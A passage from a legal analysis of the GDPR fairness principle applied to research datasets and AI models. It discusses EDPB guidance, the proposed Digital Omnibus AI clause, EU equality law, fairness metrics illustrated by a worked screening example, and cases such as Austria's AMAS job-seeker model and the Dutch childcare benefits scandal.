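| Let people report that a model has reproduced their data | Harm from memorised records | Works only after the data have come out |
| Leave out sources about people at risk of abuse or violence | Physical harm and stigmatisation | The model learns less about these people |
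| Filter a model's outputs | Disclosure to ordinary users | Anyone who has the model itself can remove the filter |

The EDPB also suggests publishing the balancing test. Outsiders can then point out a harm that the controller overlooked, although publication does not itself make the processing safer.

### Who answers for later use of a model?

A study can harm people if its data leaks, if an annotator recognises a neighbour, or if a model memorises records. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorised passages from the language model GPT-2, some containing names and contact details. A research team is responsible for harms like these because they result from its own processing.

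If an insurer later uses the readmission model to turn away applicants, the insurer is the controller and must justify the harm. The university may be a joint controller if the two decide on the use together. The EDPB wants authorities to distinguish between the people whose data was used to train a model and the people whose data the model processes later.

But the university cannot ignore the insurer. The EDPB expects developers to know something about the context in which others will use a model, including whether they intend to sell it, and to consider the further consequences of their processing. For models with many uses, it suggests controls against deepfakes, phishing and other fraud. A reasonable reading is that the university answers for its decision to release the model, given the misuse it could foresee and prevent, but not for everything others do afterwards. Publishing the model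 for anyone to download removes most of the university's ability to prevent misuse, so that decision needs the strongest justification.

The university's duty under the fairness principle may be narrower still. Article 5(1)(a) requires fair processing "in relation to the data subject", and the university never processed the data of the insurer's applicants. One of them may happen to be a patient whose record was in the training set, but the insurer would almost certainly have refused her even if the model had been trained without it, so it is hard to blame the university's use of her data for the refusal.

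Articles 25 and 35 of the GDPR, on data protection by design and DPIAs, protect more people than the fairness principle does, because they refer to risks to the rights and freedoms of "natural persons", not only data subjects. The university should therefore include the applicants in its DPIA even if harm to them would not breach the fairness principle. If it ignored them, a regulator could more easily criticise the DPIA than accuse the university of treating its patients unfairly.

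### Relatives and groups

The EDPB notes that genetic data can also expose participants' relatives, because the data can reveal inherited diseases and family relationships, and that nobody can change their genes after a leak. If the rare condition in the example is hereditary and each of the 80 identifiable patients has three close relatives, a leak would also expose 240 people who may not be in the dataset. Some of them may be data subjects themselves, because information about a patient's inherited illness can also relate to an identifiable brother or daughter.

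Harm to a group is harder to fit into the GDPR, which protects individuals. In the 1990s, researchers at Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe, who understood that it was for diabetes research. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration findings contradicted the tribe's account of its origins. The university settled with the tribe in 2010. Some of the harm affected people who had never given blood, and would have done so even if no donor could have been identified.

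The EDPB recommends an information campaign for genetic research on isolated populations. The campaign should cover any risk of discrimination or stigmatisation, and researchers should also reduce that risk. Risks to a group can therefore affect which safeguards researchers choose. But the group cannot complain to a supervisory authority as a data subject, and a member whose data the researchers never processed would struggle to show a breach of the fairness principle.

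### Promising not to use results against participants

Some harms occur only if someone acts on the results. One safeguard in paragraph 170 of the EDPB's research draft is a guarantee that results will not be used to "directly or indirectly influence or affect" the participants. The controller can make this commitment in a contract or on its own. The EDPB makes an exception for medical research, where the results may properly influence participants' healthcare.

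Suppose a university studies how students use its online courses to predict who will drop out. It could promise not to show any participant's score to tutors, and keep the scores on a system that tutors cannot open. This would prevent most of the detriment. The promise is harder to keep if the university later applies the model to all its students, because some participants will still be enrolled. The word "indirectly" suggests that it should then leave them out or ask them again.

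The promise binds only those who make it, so the university needs the same commitment from anyone it shares the data with. This safeguard is optional in the EU. UK law, however, treats research as lacking appropriate safeguards if its purpose includes making decisions about particular participants, unless it is approved medical research.

### Norway and the Baccalaureate grades

In a well-known early case about statistics and fairness, the International Baccalaureate Organization (IB) used statistics to make decisions about the people in its data. The IB, which runs a school-leaving diploma taught in many countries, cancelled its May 2020 exams because of the pandemic and calculated grades from students' coursework, their teachers' predictions and historical data about their schools.

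On 7 August 2020 Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, notified the IB that it intended to order corrections to the grades. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. Datatilsynet considered the grades unfair and inaccurate because a grade should reflect the student's own academic level, while a school's history reflects the work of other students.

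The case has the same problem as the average risk in the hospital example. A formula can predict a school's results well and still be wrong about an unusually good student at a school with poor past results. The detriment was serious because such a student might lose a university place, and it fell on an identifiable group. The IB had a good reason to avoid exams, but it had other ways to award grades.

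On 17 August, before Datatilsynet had made a final decision, the IB revised the grades, relying more on coursework and promising that nobody's grade would fall. The notice therefore remained a preliminary view and has little weight as a precedent, but it is one of the clearest examples of a regulator objecting to a statistical method because of its effect on individuals.

The reasoning about grades would also apply to researchers who let an experimental model decide which participants receive a grant or a treatment. Participants face much less risk if the researchers only study how well the model would have predicted the outcomes.

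### Shifting the risk onto the people concerned

Controllers sometimes make someone else responsible for a risk instead of reducing it. The EDPB's design elements include a rule that controllers must not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects. The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) applied this rule to OpenAI. The taskforce brought together authorities that were investigating the company, but its views were preliminary and did not bind them, as Privacy-Web (2024) pointed out.

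The taskforce objected to the idea that terms and conditions could make users responsible for what they type into the chatbot. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* quotes its view that responsibility for compliance "should not be transferred to data subjects". A company that offers a chatbot to the public should assume that people will eventually enter personal data. If the model reveals those data to someone else, the company cannot defend itself by saying that its terms prohibited entering them.

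A disclaimer about accuracy has similar limits. According to William Fry, the taskforce wanted OpenAI to tell people that its output may be biased or made up, but did not think this was enough to meet the GDPR's separate accuracy principle.

Research consent forms often shift responsibility to participants in this way. A team may tell volunteers that someone could recognise their voices, because volunteers need to know this to decide whether to take part. It should not add that they therefore accept responsibility for the consequences. A team that records family conversations should not rely on telling participants to leave other people out, since everyone mentions other people. It has to check the recordings and remove details about them itself.

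For the same reason, one of the EDPB's mitigating measures is useful only as an extra check. It lets people report that a model has reproduced their data and explain how to reproduce the result. A developer that relied on it alone to find memorised data would be leaving the testing of its model to people who may not know that their data is in the training set.

### Would the Digital Omnibus change the test?

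The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would add Article 88c, on AI, to the GDPR. According to a summary by EAIF (2026), an association of AI businesses, controllers could rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI systems, subject to the usual balancing test, stronger safeguards, data minimisation and a right to object. That right would be unconditional, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

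Governments were divided over the clause. In April 2026 the member states explicitly opposed it, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By 21 May a compromise text again included wording on legitimate interest, Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says*. The clause is now Article 88bis in the Council's negotiating position of 21 October.

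KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Council's text keeps the balancing test and requires safeguards and a right to object for all AI processing, whatever the legal basis. But this is the ordinary right to object in Article 21, which requires people to give reasons relating to their own situation and lets the controller refuse if it has compelling grounds. The Commission's version would have made an unconditional opt-out compulsory, whereas under the Council's version it would remain an optional measure that a controller can use to strengthen its case in the balancing test.

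In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb argues that under the text, companies would be presumed to have an overriding interest whenever they use personal data in connection with AI, including data that people entered decades ago and data about people who were never customers. It also argues that the safeguards add nothing, because the clause refers to Articles 21 and 24 of the GDPR, which apply anyway.

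noyb goes too far when it says that AI processing would automatically be lawful. The balancing test remains, and Fernandez (2026), in *RGPD et IA*, reports that recital 33a of the Council's text expressly denies that developing or operating AI is a legitimate interest in itself. A company would have to name a concrete aim, such as detecting fraud. noyb's point about the safeguards is stronger, because repeating existing duties protects nobody. EDRi (2026) put the worry about the Commission's version more cautiously, saying that the clause could be read as creating a presumption that extensive reuse of data is legal. That is a realistic fear. Courts tend to assume that legislators add a clause for a reason, and companies would argue that the reason was to favour AI.

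Supporters reply that the clause is a genuine gain. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that it removes legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe and confirms that consent is not the only legal basis for large-scale training. The EDPB accepted in 2024 that developers may rely on legitimate interest, but its opinion does not bind courts, so a clause in the GDPR would give developers more security.

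The data protection authorities saw no need for the clause in their joint opinion of February 2026, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Some of the people who would have to apply it are also unconvinced. Kitson (2026), in *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy*, reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals surveyed in Ireland's financial sector opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent. The sample was small, and the question did not test whether respondents knew that the law already allows this in some cases.

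The fairness principle would apply under either version, because the clause concerns only the legal basis. A company with a sound legal basis could still act unfairly by misleading people or making them responsible for its risks.

The rule against unjustified detriment would be more vulnerable to the change, because the balancing test involves much the same assessment. A company that had passed the balancing test with help from the new clause would argue that any remaining harm was justified. The clause could therefore weaken this part of the fairness principle in practice without changing its wording, unless regulators and courts assessed the harm separately.

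## When does a dataset or model discriminate unlawfully?

When people suffer a detriment because of their sex, ethnic origin or another protected characteristic, anti-discrimination law, usually called equality law in the EU, applies alongside the GDPR. It covers only certain grounds and areas of life, and it sometimes lets the person responsible justify a difference. A research dataset will seldom breach equality law on its own, but a model can once an employer, hospital or public authority acts on its output. The GDPR's fairness principle applies from the moment someone collects the data, and it probably covers some discrimination that equality law leaves out.

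### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. A lender that deducts points from women's credit scores discriminates directly. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, explain that under UK law, much of which derives from EU directives, motive is no defence and people can discriminate without realising it. Direct discrimination normally cannot be justified, apart from exceptions such as some age limits and jobs that genuinely require a particular characteristic.

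Statistical accuracy is also a weak defence to a discrimination claim. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different premiums when actuarial data supported the difference.

Past inequality often makes sex or origin a useful predictor, which gives a developer who cares only about accuracy a reason to include it in a model. Austria's employment service did so in a model for job seekers, described below. In *Fairness in Agreement With European Values*, Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues (2022) thought direct discrimination was of little concern in machine learning, because deliberately building it into a model would make the model less accurate. That is true where the characteristic is unrelated to the outcome.

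Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. For example, ranking job applicants by their longest unbroken period of employment would disadvantage many women who have taken time off to raise children. The employer can justify such a rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Binns and Kirkham point out that the claimant does not have to explain why the rule has this effect. This matters for machine learning because often nobody knows why a model works less well for one group.

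A model's opacity can also count against whoever uses it. In *Danfoss* (1989), employees could not tell how their employer had calculated their pay. The Court held that if women earned less on average across a fairly large number of employees, the employer had to prove that its pay system did not discriminate. Today's directives shift the burden of proof once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination. The GDPR is stricter, because the controller must be able to demonstrate fairness from the start.

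Proxies, meaning variables that stand in for a protected characteristic, are difficult to classify, as two judgments show. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, and at a readable height elsewhere. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had done it for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin, and that a shopkeeper who was not Roma could also complain. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and EFTA countries. The Court found no discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin, because a country of birth does not by itself reveal someone's ethnicity. A model that uses postcodes or countries of birth could therefore be discriminatory or not, depending on why its developers chose the variable and what it reveals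 in practice.

### Which grounds, in which areas of life

Four directives contain most of the EU's equality law. They protect different groups to very different extents.

| Ground | Work and vocational training | Goods and services | Education | Social protection and healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnic origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Vocational training only | Healthcare as a service; a separate directive covers state social security |
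| Religion or belief, disability, age, sexual orientation | Yes | No | Vocational training only | No |

If a hospital's screening software misses more cases among an ethnic minority, the EU's race equality directive applies, but no EU equality directive applies if it misses more cases among people over 70. National laws often fill such gaps, but they vary. In 2008 the Commission proposed extending protection against discrimination based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation beyond work, but EU governments have never agreed to it.

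Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is much wider. It prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, genetic features, language, political opinion, property, birth, disability or age, so the list is open. But the Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law, so it does not by itself give people a claim against any company that treats them badly. In *Kaltoft* (2014), a Danish childminder claimed his employer had dismissed him for being obese. The Court refused to add obesity to the directives' grounds, although it accepted that obesity may sometimes amount to a disability.

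### Does fairness reach what equality law leaves out?

The EDPB used "unlawfully discriminatory" in its definition of fairness (paragraph 69) but "unfairly discriminate" in its list of design elements (paragraph 70). If only the first wording counts, a model that works badly for older patients would pass the discrimination part of the test wherever no equality law covers age in healthcare.

The definition is the better guide to the rule, because the EDPB's list is not binding. However, one of the EDPB's own examples supports a broader meaning. In the streaming service example, the company may not "discriminate" against regular subscribers when they exercise their GDPR rights, even though a cheap subscription is not a protected characteristic under equality law.

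The definition also doesn't specify which law makes discrimination "unlawful", so it isn't confined to the four directives. The GDPR is EU law, so national regulators and courts that apply it must interpret "fairly" in line with Article 21 of the Charter. Recital 71 of the GDPR, which PANELFIT links closely to that article, warns of discriminatory effects based on political opinion, trade union membership, and genetic or health status. The directives don't list any of these as a separate ground, although their grounds of belief and disability overlap with some of them.

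The most defensible reading is that fairness covers discrimination on any ground in the Charter, whatever the sector, as long as the controller is processing the person's data. No court has confirmed this reading. Differences on other grounds, such as owning an old phone, are better treated as a possible unjustified detriment. Kasirzadeh and Clifford note that discriminatory effects are only one form of unfair outcome. A research team loses little by following the wider reading, since it would have to justify a serious disadvantage to older patients anyway.

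### How disadvantage gets into a model

A team can discriminate without ever choosing to, because disadvantage may enter at several stages of its work.

Sampling is the most familiar of these. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They also found that about 80% of the people in one widely used set of test faces, and 86% in another, had lighter skin. An average score on such a test set would have hidden most of the problem. A collection of photographs can be badly skewed even if every photograph is labelled correctly, and Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues observe that the GDPR's accuracy principle covers the quality of data but not disproportionate selection.

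Labels can do more damage, because they define what the model learns to predict. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost and treated the cost as a measure of need. The cost figures were accurate, but the measure was a poor one because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The software therefore rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

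Deleting the protected characteristic from the data rarely prevents discrimination, since other variables carry the same information. In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) give the examples of postcodes and spending patterns in credit scoring, and schools and hobbies in hiring. They recommend training first on all the relevant variables, including sensitive ones, so that developers can see how each group fares. This is good advice for measuring bias, but it is risky for a model that makes real decisions in the EU, because using sex or ethnic origin as an input may be direct discrimination. Article 9 of the GDPR separately governs whether researchers may hold sensitive data for such tests.

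A model may also make more mistakes with some people, even without a biased label. Allison Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that speech recognition systems from five large companies got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white speakers. The companies have since replaced those systems, but a similar gap can appear in any new product that has not been tested on the people who will use it.

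Equality law sometimes requires different treatment for disabled people. Binns and Kirkham stress the duty to make reasonable adjustments, which has no equivalent for race or sex. In their example, data protection law restricts the use of someone's disability as an input to an automated decision, while equality law may in practice require it. A video interview tool that marks applicants down for unusual eye movements may have to ignore them if an applicant is blind, which is possible only if someone knows the applicant is blind.

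### A screening model with nearly equal selection rates

Suppose a hospital uses a model to select people for a follow-up scan and tests it on 10,000 people, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. The illness is equally common in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| People who are ill (cases) | 800 | 200 |
| Cases selected | 720 | 160 |
| Healthy people selected (5%) | 360 | 90 |
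| All selected | 1,080 | 250 |
| Selection rate | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Cases missed | 80 (10%) | 40 (20%) |
| Share of those selected who are ill | 66.7% | 64% |
| Correct results overall | 94.5% | 93.5% |

In the table, an ill person in group B is twice as likely as one in the other group to go home without a scan. This is true even though the selection rates differ by only one percentage point, the false alarms are equal, and the model is right about 94% of the time for both groups.

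Researchers measure such differences with fairness metrics. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in both groups, or P(selected | A) = P(selected | B). Equality of opportunity requires the same selection rate among the ill people in both groups, or P(selected | A, ill) = P(selected | B, ill). The model comes close to meeting the first requirement but clearly fails the second, where the rates are 90% and 80%.

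The hospital could achieve perfect demographic parity by scanning 20 more people from group B, chosen at random from the 1,750 whom the model did not select. Both selection rates would then be 13.5%. Only 40 of those 1,750 people are ill, so the extra scans would find 20 × 40 ÷ 1,750 cases on average, or about half a case. The hospital's reported figure would improve, but the ill people whom the model misses would hardly benefit.

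Equality of opportunity is clearly the more useful metric here, but it would not always be, because it relies on the hospital's records of who is ill. If doctors have overlooked the illness in group B for years, the records contain too few cases, and the true gap may be larger than the metric shows. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, 2021) makes this objection to metrics that measure a model's errors against existing labels, since they carry over whatever inequality the labels contain.

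Metrics can also conflict. In this example the hospital could satisfy them all, because the illness is equally common in both groups. Suppose instead that 20% of group B were ill, and that the model selected 90% of ill people and 5% of healthy people in each group. It would then select 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22% of group B, compared with 13.5% of group A. Whenever the illness is more common in one group, a model with equal error rates can achieve demographic parity only if it selects ill and healthy people at the same rate, which makes it useless for finding ill people.

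### Why no metric settles the legal question

A court would first have to decide whether to compare the cases found or the cases missed. In the example, the model finds 90% of cases in group A and 80% in group B, so group B's rate is 89% of group A's. But the model misses 10% of cases in group A and 20% in group B, so it misses cases in group B twice as often. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. Of the men, 77.4% met the condition, compared with 68.9% of the women, which also gives a ratio of 89%. The Court thought this did not look like a considerable difference, but added that a smaller gap could count if it lasted for a long time. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, later found that the gap was large enough, but that the government had justified the rule.

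In *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined how the Court of Justice decides such cases. They found that the Court has no fixed threshold and no consistent choice of comparison, but adapts both to the facts. They proposed a statistic called conditional demographic disparity as a common starting point for evidence. Within each category that matters to the decision, it shows whether a group makes up a larger share of the people turned away than of those accepted. Among everyone screened, group B makes up 20.2% of those not selected and 18.8% of those selected. Among those who are ill, it makes up 33.3% of the missed cases and 18.2% of those found. The result depends heavily on the category, and choosing the category is a legal judgement.

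Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and colleagues (2023) similarly argue in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that the law does not provide a decision tree for choosing the correct metric, because judges assess the disadvantage, the comparison and the justification in context. Two hospitals with identical error rates could receive different judgments if one had ignored an affordable way to reduce the gap between groups.

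In the screening example, the outcome would probably depend on whether the hospital could justify the model. Detecting illness is a legitimate aim, so the dispute would be about necessity. The hospital could collect more examples from group B, or send people in that group for scans at a lower score. The lower threshold would find more cases but also lead to more unnecessary scans. It would also treat people differently by group, which is legally risky if the groups are ethnic. Doctors already use different reference values for men and women in some blood tests, for medical reasons. A hospital that had considered these options and recorded why it rejected them would be much better able to defend its model than one that had reported only its average accuracy.

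The size of the test set matters too. With 800 and 200 cases, a gap of ten percentage points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 80 and 20 cases, the hospital would be comparing 8 missed patients with 4, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A small test set therefore cannot show that a model is fair to a minority. According to Kasirzadeh and Clifford, the UK regulator's guidance on AI says a DPIA should explain any variation or margin of error in performance that may affect fairness.

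### Can a study discriminate if it decides nothing?

Suppose a university had developed the screening model as an experiment and never showed the results to a doctor. The people in group B would still have received the same care as everyone else, so the university would not have discriminated against them under the directives. The same applies to provoking racist output from a chatbot to study it, as the start-up in the EDPB's example of research on bias might do.

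Some research affects people even though nobody calls it a decision. A clinical trial that offers a promising treatment but excludes people who need an interpreter denies them a possible benefit, and the exclusion may be indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. A published dataset that labels the faces of identifiable members of one ethnic group as "suspicious" harms them directly, even if nobody trains a model on it. In *Feryn* (2008), the Court of Justice held that a Belgian company director's public statement that the firm would not hire immigrants was direct discrimination in recruitment, although no rejected applicant had come forward, so an identifiable victim is not always necessary.

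Studies most often come to involve decisions about people when researchers give their scores to others. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a German credit agency calculated scores and sent them to banks, which almost always refused a loan if the score was low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the banks relied on it so heavily. A university that sends experimental scores to an employment office or a lender could also be making automated decisions if the recipient relies on them that heavily.

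Under the EDPB's research draft, the team should consider the risk of discrimination before any of this happens. A team would have difficulty defending a release as fair by design if it knew that the model missed cases twice as often in group B and didn't disclose this. The objection would be strongest if the team had used group B's records to build the model.

### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

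In December 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for how it had used the nationality of childcare benefit applicants. The data use was part of a scandal in which officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The government had resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The authority found three breaches. The tax administration still held records of the second nationality of about 1.4 million Dutch citizens in 2018, although it should have deleted such records in 2014. It had searched for organised fraud by nationality. It had used the distinction between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as an indicator in a system that automatically marked some applications as risky. The authority concluded that the tax administration did not need nationality data for these purposes.

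In its 2020 investigation report, the authority called the processing unlawful, discriminatory and "therefore improper". The Dutch word for improper, *onbehoorlijk*, is the opposite of the word for "fairly" in Article 5 of the Dutch text of the GDPR. The authority therefore treated discrimination as a reason to find a breach of the fairness principle, which is rarely so clear in other decisions.

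The EU directive on race expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, so the Dutch decision is good evidence that fairness can cover discrimination that the equality directives leave out. It does not show that fairness protects people when no other law does, because the Dutch constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights also restrict unequal treatment by the state.

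### Delivery riders in Italy

Italy's Garante dealt with two food delivery companies in 2021. Foodinho, owned by the Spanish company Glovo, gave each rider an "excellence score" based partly on ratings from customers and restaurants, and let riders with high scores choose their hours first. Deliveroo also used software to distribute orders and shifts among about 8,000 riders, and recorded their location every 12 seconds.

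The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million and Deliveroo €2.5 million. It found that neither company had properly explained its system to riders. Foodinho had also failed to ensure that the scores were accurate or to let riders challenge decisions that excluded them from work. The Garante ordered Foodinho to prevent discriminatory uses of the ratings, and Deliveroo to check regularly for errors and discriminatory effects. In 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million for its treatment of more than 35,000 riders, and again ordered safeguards against discrimination through ratings.

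In both 2021 decisions, the companies were at fault for not checking whether women or migrants scored worse, and neither decision depended on figures showing that they did. A regulator can therefore act on a risk of discrimination under the GDPR when a claimant under equality law would still be collecting evidence.

An employment court in Bologna had already ruled against Deliveroo under equality law, on 31 December 2020. An earlier version of the system lowered riders' rankings if they cancelled a shift late, whatever the reason. Trade unions argued that this penalised riders who went on strike. Deliveroo answered that the software had no information about why riders cancelled. The judge held that ignoring the reason was the company's choice, and that the rule, although it applied to all riders alike, indirectly discriminated on the ground of belief, which in Italian law includes union activity.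 Deliveroo had to pay €50,000 in damages, although it had stopped using the system.

### A compulsory "Monsieur" or "Madame"

In *Mousse* (2025), the Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a single form field. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, an association that campaigns against discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender, complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, that the company did not need this information and that some people, such as those who are non-binary, could not answer correctly. The CNIL rejected the complaint. Mousse appealed, and the French court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the GDPR.

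SNCF Connect argued that it needed the title to address customers in the usual way. The Court held that this was not essential to a contract for a train journey, because the company could use a neutral greeting for everyone. It also held that the company could not rely on legitimate interest if it had not told customers what that interest was, if it collected more than was strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed the interest, in particular because of a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

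The judgment concerns lawfulness and data minimisation more than fairness, but it shows that a risk of discrimination can decide the balancing test. It also calls into question every compulsory dataset field that offers only two sexes. A team building a speech corpus may have a good reason to ask about sex, since it needs the answer to compare error rates, but the field's presence in a template is not a good reason. The team can make the question voluntary, offer more than two answers and explain why it is asking.

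### Austria's job-seeker model

In 2016, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began developing AMAS, a statistical model that estimated each job seeker's chance of finding work. The inputs listed in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a judgment of Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, include age group, sex, country group, education, health impairments, care responsibilities and previous career. The model grouped people by high, medium or low prospects, and advisers were to use the result as the starting point for an interview.

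Doris Allhutter, Florian Cech and colleagues (2020) analysed a published version of the model in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. The model gave women a weight of −0.14 and deducted a further 0.15 for care responsibilities, which it counted only for women. In a model of this type, a weight of −0.14 multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.14, or about 0.87, so a woman's estimated odds were about 13% lower than those of an otherwise identical man. They were about 25% lower if she had care responsibilities. Being 50 or older roughly halved the estimated odds.

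The AMS defended the weights as a description of the labour market as it is. The description may well be accurate, but *Test-Achats* suggests that accuracy alone would not justify using sex. A lower score could bring a woman more help or less, because the AMS planned to give the most support to the middle group. It could move her from the high group into the middle one, or from the middle group into the low one. *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, reports that people in the low group could still use 90–95% of the support measures but not expensive specialist training. EU equality law covers access to vocational training, so a woman who missed a course because of the deduction would have had a serious discrimination argument.

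No court ruled on that argument. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority banned the system from January 2021, because it saw no adequate legal basis and believed the model made automated decisions contrary to Article 22. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. The Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned this ruling in December 2023, two weeks after *SCHUFA*. It accepted that the law on the employment service provided a legal basis, even for health data, but wanted the lower court to examine whether the score in practice decided how advisers classified people.

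The Verwaltungsgerichtshof also quoted a passage from *SCHUFA* on the suitable safeguards that Article 22 requires in any national law allowing fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice used recital 71 to interpret this requirement, and said the safeguards include measures to prevent discriminatory effects.

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports the court's finding that advisers made the decisions themselves and could override the model. PPC Land adds that the AMS had trained the advisers, stopped the software from overwriting their corrections and monitored whether they accepted its results too readily. The authority's argument about bias concerned the advisers' tendency to follow a computer. Going by this account, the court did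 not examine whether the weights for sex, age or origin were discriminatory.

The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, although the authority could still try an extraordinary one. The AMS won too late to save the project. In 2020 it had to delete everything connected with AMAS, losing about €2.5 million of development work, and its head says it will not revive the system, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. The ruling is also too narrow to settle whether other employment services' models discriminate. Human control can take a model outside Article 22, but an adviser who accepts a discriminatory score still passes the discrimination on to the job seeker.

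## May researchers use sensitive data to look for bias?

Researchers may usually use sensitive data to look for bias, but they need an exception under Article 9(2) of the GDPR. Under the EDPB's Guidelines 4/2019, controllers should regularly check their algorithms and reduce bias. To check whether a model fails people of one ethnic origin more often than others, researchers need to know people's ethnic origin. Article 9(1) prohibits processing special categories of data, including data on ethnic origin, unless one of the exceptions applies.

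Age and sex are not special categories, so a team can compare men with women, or younger with older patients, on an ordinary legal basis under Article 6. The conflict concerns the other grounds in the EU's equality directives, which are ethnic origin, disability, religion or belief, and sexual orientation.

### How wide the prohibition is

The Court of Justice interprets the special categories broadly. In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian anti-corruption law required officials to declare their partners' names for publication online. The Court held that such names are special category data if they indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that the data customers enter when ordering medicines online from a pharmacy are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription.

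In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court added that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct or the controller was looking for it. If a controller collects a dataset as a whole and cannot separate the sensitive data from the rest, the prohibition applies even if only one item is sensitive.

A team therefore cannot avoid Article 9 by guessing people's sensitive characteristics. Software that predicts people's ethnic origin from their surnames produces data about ethnic origin, even when the predictions are wrong. It is less clear whether a list of surnames is special category data before anyone runs such software on it. If the possibility of an inference were enough, nearly every customer database would contain special category data.

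### Consent and published data

Researchers can ask for explicit consent, which works well with volunteers. A university that records 400 speakers to compare error rates across accents can ask each of them about their ethnic origin and accept a refusal.

Consent works badly when people depend on the organisation that asks for it. In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), Marvin van Bekkum and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of an employer that wants to audit its hiring software. Applicants may fear that refusing will lose them the job, so their consent is not freely given. The employer could fill the post first and then ask the rejected applicants, but if many refuse, the rest may not be representative. People who expect discrimination may be the most likely to refuse, and the audit would then miss the people it was meant to protect.

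A second exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice requires that the person deliberately chose to make the data accessible to everyone. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), it held that Meta could not use other data about a man's sexual orientation just because he had mentioned it at a public event. The exception may cover a politician's stated party membership, but it hardly covers a religion that a researcher has inferred from holiday photos. Data made public in this way is also a poor source for a bias test, because people who discuss their religion or sexuality in public differ from those who don't.

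### National research laws

Article 9(2)(j) allows the use of sensitive data for scientific research, but only on the basis of EU or national law. In a 2023 article, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius found no law in any member state that allowed organisations to use such data to audit AI systems. The UK had such a law while it was a member. In a thesis that reprints the article, *Where Law meets Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Bekkum lists six other places with an exception for preventing discrimination, namely Bahrain, Curaçao, Ghana, Jersey, Sint Maarten and South Africa.

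That finding is right for a company's routine audits but too pessimistic for research. Some member states have general research laws that don't mention AI but can cover a study of bias. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on sensitive data without consent if the data are necessary for the research and the controller's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned. Dutch law has a similar rule for research in the public interest where asking for consent is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

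A university hospital in Germany could probably use this route to test whether its own screening model misses more cases in one ethnic group, if it applies the Article 89 safeguards. A software company running the same test to prepare a product for sale would first have to show that its work was genuinely scientific. National laws differ, so a project with partners in several countries may have a legal route in one but not another.

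### The AI Act's exception

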